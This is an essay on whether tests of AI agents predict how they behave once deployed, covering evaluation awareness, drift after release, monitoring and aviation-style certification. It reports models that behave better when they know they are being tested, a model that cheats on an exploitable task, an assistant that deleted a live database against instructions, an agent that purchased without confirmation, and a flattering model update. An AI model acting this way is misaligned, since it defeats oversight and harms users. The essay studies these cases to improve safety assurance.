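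The size of the effect varies between experiments. Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements such as "this is a test" in the written reasoning of models with downloadable weights, and found at most small changes in the answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises this work and also cites Schoen and colleagues, who did something similar and found that the rate of covert actions changed. The difference may come from the models or from the behaviour each team measured.

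The strongest recent effect comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of trials, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

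peralice calls the work very tentative, and it compares only one change to one environment. The line also told the model that it was being tested, which isn't the same as the model working this out for itself. In a separate programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 still cheated. So its good results on obvious temptations may say little about how it behaves in less obvious ones.

Anthropic has measured how often test awareness seems to matter in its own audits. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored this high in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the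 company's report on Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the score counts cases where test awareness shaped a substantive choice but doesn't show whether the model would have chosen better or worse without it. The 43% is therefore not the share of real conversations in which the model would have behaved worse.

A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see what changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Suppressing the representation may also disturb other parts of the model's activity, which could explain some of the extra cooperation.

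This uncertainty already affects official assessments. An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Nobody has shown that test awareness changes how often a refund agent overpays. The shop could look for an effect by comparing the agent's failure rate in tests with its rate on similar real requests. If the agent overpaid in 1% of simulated conversations and 3% of real ones, the cause might be test awareness or unrealistic tests, but either way the shop would know not to rely on the 1% figure.

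### Drift, and what monitoring adds

An agent's success rate can also change after release because its customers' requests change. Suppose the refund agent succeeds with 98% of simple refunds and 70% of exchanges that involve two payment cards. If the exchanges make up 10% of requests, its overall success rate is 95.2%. If they rise to 40% after Christmas, the rate falls to 86.8%, even though the agent is the same and would get the same score on the old tests.

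Tests may also be a poor sample of real work from the start. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Rabanser and colleagues list agents that failed in use after passing their developers' internal assessments. Replit's programming assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

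Many engineers would reply that tests were never meant to be the only safeguard. A team can also release a new version to a small share of customers, watch the results and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Real customers, unlike simulated ones, give the agent no reason to think it is being tested, and their requests are the ones that matter. Anthropic recommends combining evaluations with monitoring, A/B tests (which compare versions given to different groups of users), user feedback and regular reading of traces.

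How much this helps depends on whether the shop can recognise a failure when it happens. Code can compare every refund with the payment on the order and raise an alarm at once. Customers seldom complain about being refunded too much, so their feedback would miss most overpayments. A refund to someone who wasn't entitled to one is harder still to detect, because a person has to read the conversation. Anthropic notes that monitoring lacks a known right answer to grade against. If 1% of refunds go to people who don't qualify, someone who reads 100 random refund conversations has only a 63% chance of finding at least one.

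Small releases also miss rare failures. If the agent overpays one customer in 1,000, a trial release to 500 customers has a 39% chance of producing at least one overpayment. A full release to 10,000 customers a month would produce about ten a month, which the shop would discover after paying them. That may be acceptable when the agent handles payments for kettles, but not when a single mistake could delete a database.

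A staged release can also fail to catch a bad update, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The company released an update that flattered users and encouraged rash decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that its evaluations before release had looked good, and that the few users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific evaluation for flattery. The A/B test worked as intended, but it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. Wider use revealed the problem, which supports monitoring, but by then the update had reached a great many people.

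Monitoring is a good substitute for assuming that test results predict behaviour in use, provided that failures are visible, frequent enough to notice and easy enough to undo. Otherwise, the team has to prevent them in code or require a person's approval before the agent acts. The team can turn each failure that monitoring finds into a new test, so that the test suite stays current as customers change.

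### Certifying learned components

Aviation applies the old assurance habits most strictly. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They then measure which code those tests execute. Any unexecuted code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function nobody asked for.

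For the most critical software, the standard requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests show that each condition can change the result on its own. If a program pays a refund only when the customer is verified and the request is on time, three tests are enough. One meets both conditions, one fails only the first, and one fails only the second.

A trained network breaks this chain because nobody can point to the weights that implement a particular requirement. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of MC/DC for networks and a tool, DNNCov, that measures it along with several kinds of neuron coverage. One of its examples is TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre of a taxiway. These measurements can help engineers inspect a network, but engineers can't trace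 an inactive neuron to a missing requirement, as they can with an unexecuted line of code under DO-178C.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead requires much of the proof to come from the data and the training process, an approach it calls "learning assurance". Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The developer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. For a taxiway camera, these might include the range of light, weather and runway markings. The developer then has to show that the data represents that domain, that the finished model was tested on separate data, and that it performs well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. Developers still have to produce evidence for each requirement, but that evidence concerns data and measured performance rather than particular lines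 of code.

Car makers have made a similar change. Their older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. A camera system can mistake a lorry for the sky without malfunctioning, so a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to select and manage the AI's data.

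A shop could borrow the design domain by specifying which products, languages and kinds of request its agent may handle, and sending everything else to a person. The domain is much harder to define for conversation than for a taxiway, because customers can write anything and the model may have to judge whether a request is inside the domain. EASA's guidance also applies to models that do not change after approval, a condition that a shop renting its model can meet only while the provider keeps the same version available.
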